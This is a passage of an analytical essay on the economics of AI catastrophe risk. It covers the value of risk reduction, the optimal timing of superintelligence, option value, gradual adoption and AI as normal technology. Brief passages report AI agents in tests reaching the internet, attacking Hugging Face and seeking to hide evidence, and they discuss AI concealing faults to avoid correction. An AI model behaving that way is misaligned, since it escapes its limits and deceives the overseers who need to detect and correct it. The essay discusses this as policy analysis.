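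But a policy's benefit depends on how much it reduces the risk, and that reduction may be much smaller than the risk itself. On the superforecasters' figure, a policy has to remove about 2% of the danger to lower each person's yearly risk by one in a million. A law that binds every frontier lab might do that. A single researcher or donor, whose work changes the odds by perhaps one in a billion, is much closer to Pascal's position. The prudential case is therefore stronger for governments than for individuals. How much a government should spend at these odds depends on the value people place on their own survival, which the economist Charles Jones has built into a model of safety spending.

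## What a lower risk is worth and what delay costs

Governments put a price on small cuts in the risk of death, for instance when they decide whether a safer road junction is worth building. They use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. If 10,000 people will each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they will pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US agencies use a value of about $10 million.

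Jones (2025) applies it to AI in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to each person who faces it. That is more than a year of US output per head, about $85,000. Spread over two decades, it comes to $5,000 a year, or 5% to 6% of GDP. The calculation does not include the value of future generations.

Jones compares the result with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3% and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of GDP by cutting back on economic activity to avoid it. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large as the mortality risk from Covid-19. Jones does not put much weight on the comparison, and concedes that nobody thinks 4% was the ideal amount to give up.

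The comparison with Covid also justifies spending less than the official $10 million value of a life does. Giving up 4% of a year's GDP to escape a 0.3% risk of death implies that a life is worth about 13 years of GDP per head, while $10 million is nearly 120 years' worth. At the Covid rate, escaping a 1% risk of death from AI would justify spending about 1.3% of GDP a year for a decade. Either people did too little about Covid, or the official value overstates what they will pay to avoid a large danger that everyone shares.

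### Jones's model of safety spending

Knowing what a lower risk is worth doesn't settle how much to spend, because the money may not lower the risk by much. In Jones's model, a society chooses what share of its income to spend on safety during the years before a single moment of danger, which is ten years away in his baseline. The probability of extinction is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, x is the spending, φ is the fraction of the risk that spending could ever remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. Jones sets α by asking what fraction of the removable risk would disappear if the society spent a year's GDP on safety. Nobody has measured this fraction, and he assumes it is half. He also assumes that half the risk is removable and that δ₀ is 1%. Spending a year's GDP would then cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

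The society should keep spending until another dollar of safety is worth no more than another dollar of consumption. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, this condition becomes

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is the worth of a person's remaining years, measured in years of consumption. A value of $10 million is about 180 years of consumption. If effectiveness is 0.01, a deliberately low guess, and the risk is 1%, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so the society should spend a little under 2% of GDP.

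The full solution at the baseline is much higher, 15.8% of GDP a year. It falls to 8.3% if the risk is only 0.5%, or if a life is worth $5 million instead of $10 million. It rises to 29.5% if people also care about one future generation as large as the present one.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges, including a risk from 0% to 2% and a value of life from $5 million to $15 million. With no weight on future generations, the best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1%, and 65.1% of the runs justified spending at least 1%. Another 33.1% justified spending nothing, mostly because they combined a low risk with ineffective spending. When he raised the maximum risk to 10%, 86.5% of runs justified at least 1%. Most runs justify that much because a life is worth so many years of income that even a small cut in the risk of losing it is valuable.

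These figures come from Jones's draft of January 2025, and they don't fit his starting arithmetic. At the baseline, spending a year's GDP on safety costs $85,000 a person and lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth only $25,000 at $10 million a life. Yet the model's best plan costs about $134,000 a person over the decade and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. The mismatch seems to arise because the risk formula includes ten years of spending but the cost formula includes only one year of lost consumption.

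If both formulas count ten years, the best share at the baseline drops to zero. A rough recalculation over the same ranges suggests that about one run in six would justify some spending, instead of two in three. The best share then depends heavily on the risk. On Jones's assumptions about effectiveness, spending is worthwhile once the risk is above about 2.4%. At 5%, the median answer in the survey of AI researchers, the best share is about 8% of GDP a year.

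In a chapter published later in 2025, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP can be justified in most scenarios. Spending 1% for a decade costs $8,500 a person, so it has to lower the risk by 0.085 percentage points to pay for itself. That is a twelfth of a 1% risk but less than a fiftieth of a 5% risk. The claim is therefore plausible if one accepts the researchers' median, but much less plausible if one accepts the superforecasters' 0.38%.

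### What governments should pay

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, propose a US government spending package that includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

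Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays the whole cost at once and gets the benefit only after ten years, and they discount at 7% a year. This reduces the benefit to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About $517 billion of it goes to Americans who are already alive.

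The 0.1-point reduction in risk is the least well-supported number in this calculation. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining thousands of worlds that fit everything we know about ours, and saying that the package would surely prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. That is a judgement, though a modest one, and their best guess is 0.5 points.

Most of the money in the package goes to pandemics. At most $10 billion goes to AI safety and governance, which is about $30 for each American. At $10 million a life, $30 is worth spending if it lowers a person's risk of death by three in a million. That is less than a thousandth of the superforecasters' estimate of the danger from AI. So the first billions are easy to justify, unless the research achieves nothing or does harm by helping developers build dangerous systems sooner. The best projects come first and each further billion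 probably buys less, so it doesn't follow that spending hundreds of billions a year would be worthwhile.

Shulman and Thornley also show why a country acting alone will spend too little. Everyone on Earth gains from a lower risk of extinction, but each government counts mainly the benefits to its own citizens. A $1 trillion programme that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would fail their test for the United States but pass it for a group of countries that shared the bill.

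They avoid arguments about future generations. Someone who gives full weight to everyone who might ever live should accept enormous sacrifices today for tiny reductions in the risk, and no democratic government could sustain such a policy. They think an ordinary cost–benefit policy would reduce the risk almost as much.

### From small risks to large ones

US agencies infer the value of a statistical life mainly from the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs, where the added chance of death is small, often around one in 10,000 a year. An AI catastrophe might be a hundred or a thousand times as likely, but nobody can pay a thousand times as much to avoid it. Each further dollar is also harder to give up as people hand over more of their income.

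How much this matters depends on a person's risk aversion, which economists measure by how quickly extra consumption loses its value to her as she consumes more. When risk aversion is 1, called log utility, doubling her consumption halves what another dollar is worth to her. When it is 2, the figure in Jones's spending model, doubling cuts that worth to a quarter.

Suppose her risk aversion is 2 and she values a year of life at six times her annual consumption, roughly the figure for an average American. She would then give up 5.7% of her consumption for the rest of her life to escape a 1% risk of death, close to the 6% that simple multiplication gives. She would give up 37.5% to escape a 10% risk and 75% to escape a 50% risk, whereas multiplication gives 60% and an impossible 300%. The $10 million figure is therefore a fair guide for risks of a few per cent if people can spread the payments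 over their lives, but it overstates what they would pay to escape larger risks.

The figure of $10 million a life is also American. Poorer people will pay less for the same cut in risk because they need the money more, so applying the figure worldwide would overstate what most people are willing to give up.

### How much risk faster growth is worth

The discussion so far has covered only the dangers of AI. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023, published in a journal in 2024) asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for much faster economic growth.

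In Jones's simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction in each year of use. Society should keep using AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. Today the ratio is about six, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and Jones puts consumption at $40,000. The ratio rises as people get richer, because their lives are better and they need an extra dollar less, and how fast it rises depends on their risk aversion.

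With log utility it rises slowly and reaches ten only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years. So a society with log utility should accept a 33% total risk of extinction in exchange for that growth. If risk aversion is 2, consumption needs to grow by only 57%, which takes four and a half years and carries a total risk of 4%. If risk aversion is 3, the society should stop after about two and a half years, at a total risk of 2%. And if the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the society shouldn't use the AI at all, even with log utility.

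When risk aversion is above 1, consumption alone can improve life only up to a limit, so even infinite wealth would be only somewhat better than what people have now. Jones shows this in a second model, where the whole risk comes at once when the society adopts AI. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
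|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| About 1 (log utility) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The acceptable risk rises again when AI also halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The ceiling on the value of consumption does not limit the value of longer life, and people can weigh the lower death rate directly against the danger from AI because both are chances of dying.

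The figures in the table all depend on Jones's inputs as well as his formula. In his later paper he puts American consumption at $56,000, which lowers the value of a year of life from six times consumption to about four and a half times. In the simple model with a risk aversion of 2, the acceptable risk then rises from 4% to about 7%.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find the same threshold in a model where the danger builds up as the economy grows. When risk aversion is above 1, society should tolerate very little existential risk, however fast AI makes the economy grow, but it should tolerate far more when risk aversion is 1 or below.

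Jones notes two things his model leaves out. It doesn't include the option of waiting to decide until safety research has lowered the risk, which might be the better choice for a society. It also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's odds are the same. Many people feel that the risk of extinction is worse and would want lower cutoffs.

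Faster growth alone is a poor reason to accept the risk that worried researchers describe. For someone with a risk aversion of 2 or 3, it justifies a risk of at most 2% to 5%, and the researchers' median estimate is at the top of that range. Medical progress is a much better reason. If AI would double the human lifespan, almost every estimate in the surveys is below the highest risk worth accepting, and the case for delay then depends on whether waiting would make the launch safer.

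### The cost of delay to people now alive

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the medical argument furthest. He considers only the interests of people who already exist and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine might hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years on average.

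If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch that carries a risk x of killing everyone raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97.1%. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the cutoff would be 33.3%.

Bostrom says in a footnote that x can also stand for the fraction of people the launch kills. On that reading, the rule permits a launch certain to kill 97 of every 100 people, provided the other three live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept that, so adding up years of life must leave out something people care about.

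The choice is rarely now or never, however, and most of his paper is about when to launch. Waiting gives safety researchers time to lower the risk, but people go on dying in the meantime. Let p₀ be the risk today, r the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The best time to wait is then

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

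or zero if that comes out negative.

The best delays in the tables of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* are mostly short. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years, and at 5% the best choice is to launch at once. Very fast safety progress favours an early launch because the work is soon finished, and very slow progress does too because waiting achieves little. If people discount the future at 3% a year, the best delay for a 20% starting risk rises from about eight months to 2.6 years.

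Bostrom also considers a version in which safety work goes fastest just after AGI becomes available, when researchers can study the real system. The best plan is then often to reach AGI quickly and pause before deploying it widely. If AGI were available now, the pause would last about four months at a starting risk of 5%, 1.3 years at 20% and 6.3 years at 80%. He adds that the analysis alone doesn't support any particular policy, since a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

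One of his inputs greatly overstates the harm of delay. He gives people 40 years of remaining life by assuming that they die at a constant rate of 2.5% a year. But the 170,000 deaths a day that he cites come to about 62 million a year, less than 0.8% of the world's population. Most people will die in old age, many years from now, so far fewer would die during a short delay than his formula implies. If the death rate is 1% a year, and the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight and a half years, instead of the eight months that his 2.5% rate gives. If the risk starts at 5%, launching at once is still best.

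In *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a discussion of the paper on the LessWrong forum, readers also objected strongly to Bostrom's assumption about what people want. They pointed out that people now alive want their children to live well and don't want the world to end, and that a count of life-years leaves out both wishes. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours waiting but concern for ageing parents favours haste, and that the paper explores one moral view, which he doesn't consider the whole truth.

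Others objected that Bostrom models AI as almost the only route to a much longer life. If ordinary medical research could slow ageing within a few decades, people would lose less by waiting, and he agrees that such a breakthrough would justify longer delays. Another reader argued that permanent servitude would be worse than death, and that a few powerful people who controlled a superintelligence might impose it on everyone else. A model that includes only life and death leaves out this possibility. This is the political problem again, and it strengthens the case for care over who launches a superintelligence and on what terms.

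Some of the people the argument is meant to help don't welcome it. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is 58 and so has more to lose from a delay than most people, but he calls the push for faster AI abhorrent in present circumstances. In *Full speed ahead*, he worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

### Astronomical waste

Bostrom's better-known argument supports the opposite conclusion. *Astronomical Waste* (2003) argues that anyone who gives equal weight to all possible people should accept a delay of more than ten million years to lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. The resources of the stars could support an enormous number of happy lives, so every year before people begin to use them is a huge loss. But those resources will last for billions of years, and a delay of ten million years would waste only about 1% of one billion years.

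Almost all the value in that argument belongs to people who don't exist yet, so the prudential case can't use it to justify a long delay. If only people alive now count, a delay of even a century is far too long, because nearly all of them would die before it ended.

### When faster progress lowers the total risk

Slowing down may not reduce the danger even in the long run. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins with a model in which the yearly chance of catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is. As technology improves, humanity passes once through each level of danger, so the total risk depends on how long it spends at each.

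If the hazard is 0.2% a year for a dangerous period of 50 years and then falls to zero, the chance of a catastrophe is about 9.5%. Doubling the speed of technological progress shortens the period to 25 years and lowers the chance to 4.9%. If the danger never fades, a catastrophe will eventually happen at any speed, so going faster does no harm in the long run. Stopping is the worst choice, because people would then live with today's hazard forever.

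Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue that the danger might fade as people grow richer. As in Jones's model, richer people value their lives more highly relative to another dollar of consumption, so they are willing to give up more for safety. Risk can then rise at first and later fall, as pollution has done in some countries, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Faster growth gets people to the safe part of the curve sooner. In the December 2025 version of their paper, they conclude that the risk-minimising rate of technological growth is typically positive and may well be high.

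Thorstad, who doubts that the danger will soon pass, objected that Aschenbrenner's original 2020 model made consumption the source of the danger. According to a *Summary* of his *High Risk, Low Reward*, the most worrying risks probably come from technology itself, so consuming less would not necessarily make people safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner made the hazard depend on technology in the 2024 version, and they think this answers his objection.

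Their conclusion is much weaker for AI than for growth in general, and they give most of the reasons themselves. It depends on everything that affects the risk speeding up together. If AI capability accelerates but safety research, laws and institutions don't, the total risk can rise. In one of their examples, the chance of survival falls to zero.

The result also concerns the danger of living with a technology, such as an arsenal of nuclear weapons. But much of the danger from superintelligence comes from creating it. If creating it carries a 5% risk whenever it happens, doing so sooner doesn't lower that risk, and it raises the risk if safety research needs time.

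A reader of *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested a third option. A society could keep the same rate of growth but put a larger share of its resources into safety, which would flatten the curve rather than move the society along it faster. This is closer to what most people who work on AI risk are trying to do.

A further problem is that Trammell and Aschenbrenner measure the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, not the chance that it happens within the lifetimes of people now alive. Someone aged 50 has no personal stake in a disaster a century from now. Faster progress that moves a dangerous period from the next century into this one may help humanity as a whole but raise the risk for everyone alive today.

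### What a year's delay has to buy

Suppose a developer has built an AI that could end ageing, but launching it today carries a 5% risk of killing everyone. A government is considering delaying the launch by a year. How much must the delay reduce the risk to be worthwhile for people now alive?

Among 8.2 billion people, one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 82 million expected deaths. If the launch is delayed by a year, about 62 million more people will die before it. Counting lives alone, the delay must therefore lower the risk by about 0.76 percentage points to break even.

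Two corrections bring this down a little. An immediate launch would have saved those 62 million only if it had succeeded, which has a probability of 95%. And a delay gives everyone else another year of ordinary life before they face the danger. If p is the risk today, m the share of people who die in a year and L the years of life that success would bring, the cut has to be at least

[m(1 − p) − 1/L]/(1 − m)

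With p at 5%, m at 0.76% and L at 1,400 years, this comes to 0.65 percentage points. Waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from 5% to 4.35% or less, a reduction of about an eighth or more.

The table gives the same calculation for other starting risks. The last column shows the results if success added only 20 years to the 40 that people have left on average. Those who die during the delay would then miss much less.

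| Risk if launched today | Cut needed if success brings 1,400 years | As a share of the risk | Cut needed if success adds 20 years |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.38% | 0.69 points | more than all of it | 0.25 points |
| 1% | 0.68 points | 68% | 0.24 points |
| 5% | 0.65 points | 13% | 0.16 points |
| 20% | 0.54 points | 3% | none |

If a successful launch would give people 1,400 more years of life and the risk of death is the superforecasters' 0.38%, a one-year delay would lose more lives than it saved, even if it made the launch perfectly safe. At a 20% risk, the delay would need to remove only a small part of the danger to be worthwhile. If the reward is only 20 more years, an extra year of ordinary life before facing that 20% risk is worth having even if the delay doesn't reduce the risk at all.

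These figures are averages, and people's interests differ widely, as Bostrom stresses. At a launch risk of 5% and a reward of 1,400 years, a patient with a 5% chance of dying within the year would want the delay only if it removed nearly all the danger. A healthy 20-year-old, whose chance of dying in a year is about 0.07%, would gain from a delay that reduced the danger even slightly. A government that gives extra weight to the old and the sick has more reason to hurry than the table suggests.

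Each further year of delay has to pass the same test against the remaining risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) similarly concludes that waiting is worthwhile only while safety work lowers the launch risk faster than other dangers build up. If safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, a year's delay narrowly fails the test in the table when the launch risk is 5% and easily passes when it is 20%. *'The AI Dilemma'* (Houlden, 2024) extended Jones's model to allow for pauses, and its answer was equally sensitive. Houlden later found an error in the code, and in the corrected version some pauses were worthwhile after all.

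The test therefore favours a delay when the danger is several per cent or more and safety research is making real progress. But it assumes the developer has only one chance to get the launch right. If people could notice and undo a mistake after the launch, they would have less reason to wait.

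## Whether mistakes with AGI could be corrected afterwards

People have made most technologies safe by correcting mistakes after they happened. Flying became safe largely because investigators worked out why aircraft had crashed and regulators made manufacturers fix the cause. Drug regulators withdraw medicines found to be dangerous, even years after approving them. Naudé and Dimitri want societies to steer AGI more strongly than narrow AI, and the best reason to do so is that correcting mistakes afterwards might not work for AGI.

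Trial and error works when people survive a mistake, notice it in time and can still correct it. With advanced AI, any of these conditions could fail.

### What could make correction fail

Extinction is the clearest example of a mistake that nobody can correct, but lesser mistakes can also be permanent. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) treats research as irreversible, because people who have learned to build bombs will always know how. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it learned in training, can't recall the copies. Dependence on a technology is easier to undo, though doing so may still be hard. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) use the example of secondary schools, which may be unable to give up chatbots even if it becomes clear that students learn less with them.

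The speed of AI development matters because people need time to notice a problem and agree on what to do. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs the frontier lab Anthropic, compares AI to the hobbits in *The Lord of the Rings* and political institutions to Treebeard, a wise tree who takes a whole day to say hello. He writes that in four years AI went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

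The gap would widen if AI sped up its own development. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed applies to well-specified tasks. Sceptics quoted in *Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 essay by an OpenAI employee, replied that Anthropic's spending on computing power had grown even faster, which might explain the gain. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Naam calculates that the feedback from AI to better AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If he is right, governments probably have years rather than weeks to react. But even without an explosion, a company can react too slowly. In July 2026, OpenAI took 11 days to notice that its agents had reached the public internet.

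The third condition fails if a system resists correction. Researchers call a system that accepts correction "corrigible". Unlike a cracked aircraft wing, a capable AI with the wrong goal might hide its fault, because according to the instrumental convergence thesis it would try to stay switched on and unchanged. The agents that attacked Hugging Face looked for ways to hide evidence, but most of them stopped when OpenAI's test runs ended, so the incident is much better evidence of concealment than of resistance to shutdown.

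### The value of keeping a choice open

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more information arrives. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that it can justify holding off on an irreversible step, even for a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk.

Suppose a society can adopt a technology now or one period later, and only two periods matter. If the technology is safe, using it everywhere is worth 10 per period. If it is harmful, using it is worth −60 per period. The chance that it is harmful is 10%, so one period of use is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3 on average. By the end of the first period, everyone will know whether the technology is harmful, even if the society has not adopted it.

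If the society can withdraw, it should adopt at once. Adopting is worth 3 on average in the first period. In the second, the society keeps the technology only if it is safe, which is worth 9 on average, so the total is 12. Waiting is worth only the second period's 9. If the odds and payoffs are the same but adoption is permanent, the society should wait, because adopting now is worth 3 on average in each period, or 6 in total, and waiting is still worth 9.

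Waiting pays here because the society will learn something and can act on it. A delay that teaches nobody anything merely postpones the gamble.

### Acemoglu and Lensman's case for gradual adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman extend this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster at some unknown date, after which it does damage in every sector that uses it, and some of those sectors will be unable to switch back. The damage is proportional to the technology's capability, since an AI that writes better can also spread more convincing disinformation. People learn about the danger by watching time pass without a disaster, and they learn equally fast no matter how many sectors have switched.

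A sector should switch when

gain from using the new technology now > μ × λ × η × lasting loss if the sector is stuck

Here μ is the current probability that the technology will cause a disaster, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if there is going to be one, and η is the chance that a sector can't switch back. If every sector could always switch back, η would be zero, and each sector should adopt the technology as soon as it was better than the old one.

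Each year without a disaster lowers μ, the probability that one is coming. In the paper's numerical example, μ starts at 20%, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average. By Bayes' rule, μ falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. Sectors where a disaster would do little damage should therefore adopt the technology first and the most dangerous sectors last, and adoption should usually speed up over time.

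Surprisingly, they find that a faster-improving technology can justify slower adoption. The lasting loss grows with the technology, so its present value is the first year's loss divided by the gap between the discount rate and the technology's growth rate. With a discount rate of 4%, growth of 2.6% makes the present value 71 times the first year's loss, and growth of 3.8% makes it 500 times. A short delay also matters less when growth is faster, because more of the benefit lies far in the future.

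In the example, a disaster does damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors that have switched can't switch back. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the technology grows at 2.6% and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%. By the same formula, the first sectors switch after about 9 years with the faster-growing technology instead of 18, but the most dangerous ones switch later.

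These dates depend heavily on the inputs. Part of the delay arises because the two technologies start out equally good, so switching gains little at first. If a disaster would arrive within five years on average instead of 20, full adoption would take only about 21 years in the slower case and 25 in the faster. If the damage is smaller than what the new technology produces, faster growth justifies faster rather than slower adoption. The model also assumes that growth stays below the discount rate, so it can't describe the explosive growth that some people expect from AGI.

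Companies switch too early in this model because they count only the damage to themselves. Sectors may also switch in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman point out that AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. A single tax on AI use would delay every sector without changing the order. A separate tax for each sector could correct both the timing and the order, but the government would have to know the likely damage in each. A simpler rule lets the less dangerous sectors choose freely and keeps the technology out of the others until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some rule of this kind always improves on no regulation, and they see a similar idea in the European Union's stricter treatment of "high-risk" uses of AI.

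Sector limits work well for harms that stay within the sectors using the technology, such as biased hiring or bad teaching. They would do much less against an AI that copies itself across the internet, because the damage would also reach sectors that had never adopted it.

### When people can learn only by using the technology

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, reaches the opposite conclusion to Acemoglu and Lensman by changing one assumption. In their model, society learns about a technology's harms without adopting it, whereas Gans assumes that harms show up only when people use it. A new social media algorithm, for example, may look harmless at first but change people's behaviour once it is widely used.

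In his model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology. The table applies this to the earlier example. If people learn only by using the technology, a society that waits knows no more in the second period than in the first, so waiting is worth only 3.

| How people learn | Can they withdraw? | Adopt everywhere now | Wait one period | Best choice |
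|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| By waiting | Yes | 12 | 9 | Adopt everywhere |
| By waiting | No | 6 | 9 | Wait |
| By use | Yes | 12 | 3 | Adopt everywhere |
| By use | No | 6 | 3 | Adopt in 75% of the economy, worth 6.4 |

Learning from use can even justify adoption by a pessimist. If the chance of harm is 15%, a period of use loses 0.5 on average, and a society that expected to learn nothing would never adopt. A society that learns from use should adopt in just under half the economy, even if it can't withdraw. If it can withdraw, the experiment is worthwhile up to a 25% chance of harm. (The formula in Gans's draft of January 2024 gives 33%, but his own payoffs imply 25%.)

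This is a good argument for releasing AI whose likely harms are modest and reversible. It fails for a catastrophe that kills everyone, because there would be no second period in which to use the lesson. Nobody could sue after an extinction either, so it matters less here that making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them in advance, as Gans argues in another paper. Early use can still reveal warning signs, but researchers can get many of those from tests. OpenAI had not released its agents to anyone when they attacked Hugging Face, yet outsiders learned a great deal from what the agents did.

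In practice people learn about a technology both by scaling it up and by letting time pass. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a company that learns in both ways and can't scale the technology down again. The company gains more from success than society does, or suffers less from failure, and the regulator doesn't know how the company learns. They prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the regulator the best worst-case guarantee. This limit caps how far the company may have scaled up by each date, and the regulator adjusts it as news comes in.

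The regulator sets the speed limit at the pace it would choose if it ran the company itself. The company may go slower, and when it does, it keeps open the option of stopping if bad news arrives, which also benefits society. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, among policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would still want to keep later. However, their model has a single company and a regulator that can enforce the limit, so it leaves out the race between developers.

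### The Collingridge dilemma and what extra time is for

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why mistakes with a technology are hard to correct. Early in a technology's life, people can easily change it but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. For example, oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, and the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped only in 2021. Collingridge advised preferring choices that are easy to reverse and keeping alternatives available.

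Gans sees the same danger in AI. Developers concentrate on a few designs, and by the time a harm appears, the dominant design may be so far ahead that nobody can switch to a safer one. Military requirements similarly shaped the choice of nuclear reactors, and designs that might have been safer were passed over. He suggests that governments fund a wider range of AI designs before they know which they will need.

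In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) uses the first half of the dilemma to explain why he thought a pause made little sense in 2023. He saw little use for the extra time, because models could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or hacking. Studying their alignment was like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thinks the models of 2026 are informative enough that an extra year or two spent advancing alignment could greatly reduce the risk. His three-step plan for pacing is meant to provide that time without halting training.

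The argument explains why the value of delay can rise over time, but it doesn't settle when to slow down. Researchers will probably learn more from next year's models than from this year's, so the same reasoning could justify postponing a slowdown forever. Rising danger limits how long it can be postponed. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one at OpenAI could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The best time to slow down would be when models are informative but can't yet do irreparable damage, and nobody knows how long that period will last.

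His account also undervalues the time a pause in 2023 would have provided. Alignment researchers may have had little to study, but legislators could have used the time to write laws and train inspectors. Amodei himself now counts time for public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down. Meanwhile, the second half of the dilemma has begun to apply. AI companies rely on AI to write most of their code, and Anthropic has filed for a stock market listing, so a slowdown now would meet more resistance from customers and investors.

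In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommend steps to take before the evidence of danger is clear. These steps would have little downside if the danger proved overblown, but would let governments slow AI development later if they had to.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, think people will have plenty of time to correct mistakes. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform societies. They offer this comparison as a description of AI today, a prediction about its future and a recommendation about how to treat it.

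Their prediction assumes that a laboratory result must pass through several stages before it changes society. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people decide to use them. Then organisations, laws and habits have to change, which is often the slowest part. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. Each stage has its own limits on speed, and a more capable model removes few of them.

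*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) restates the central claim that AI brings benefits and risks when people deploy it, not when they develop it. Societies therefore have many chances to shape the outcome and needn't worry as much about how fast capability grows. According to the guide, self-improvement probably won't change this, because an AI can't remove outside obstacles by improving its own design. The guide also argues that people can control AI without first solving alignment, and that this doesn't seem particularly hard. In a 2026 interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan again said that the large effects would take decades, not months or years.

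Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea of AGI as a turning point. In *AGI is not a milestone* (May 2025), they argued that no level of capability will lead to sudden effects, and they later added that people may not know whether they have built AGI, even afterwards. If they are right, societies will never reach a point at which trial and error stops working.

### Resilience or restriction

Slow adoption protects people much less from deliberate misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, accept that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change their habits. They argue that the risk of misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. The best response is resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

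They oppose relying on what they call nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands. Nonproliferation was feasible for nuclear weapons because building them requires enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no such bottleneck, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. To keep dangerous abilities from spreading, a government would have to license models and restrict downloads, and would probably need to tighten its rules with each advance. One breakthrough that made training cheap could then make these controls ineffective.

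Defenders have coped with powerful tools before. Programs that find software flaws at a scale no person could match have been free to download for years, and are now a standard part of cyberdefence. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict encryption because criminals might use it, but encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. For biological threats, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and tracking of dangerous materials, which would help whether or not AI was involved. They admit that restricting access may help for a short time, and that the US government is bad at the patient, ordinary policymaking that resilience requires.

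### Where the critics disagree

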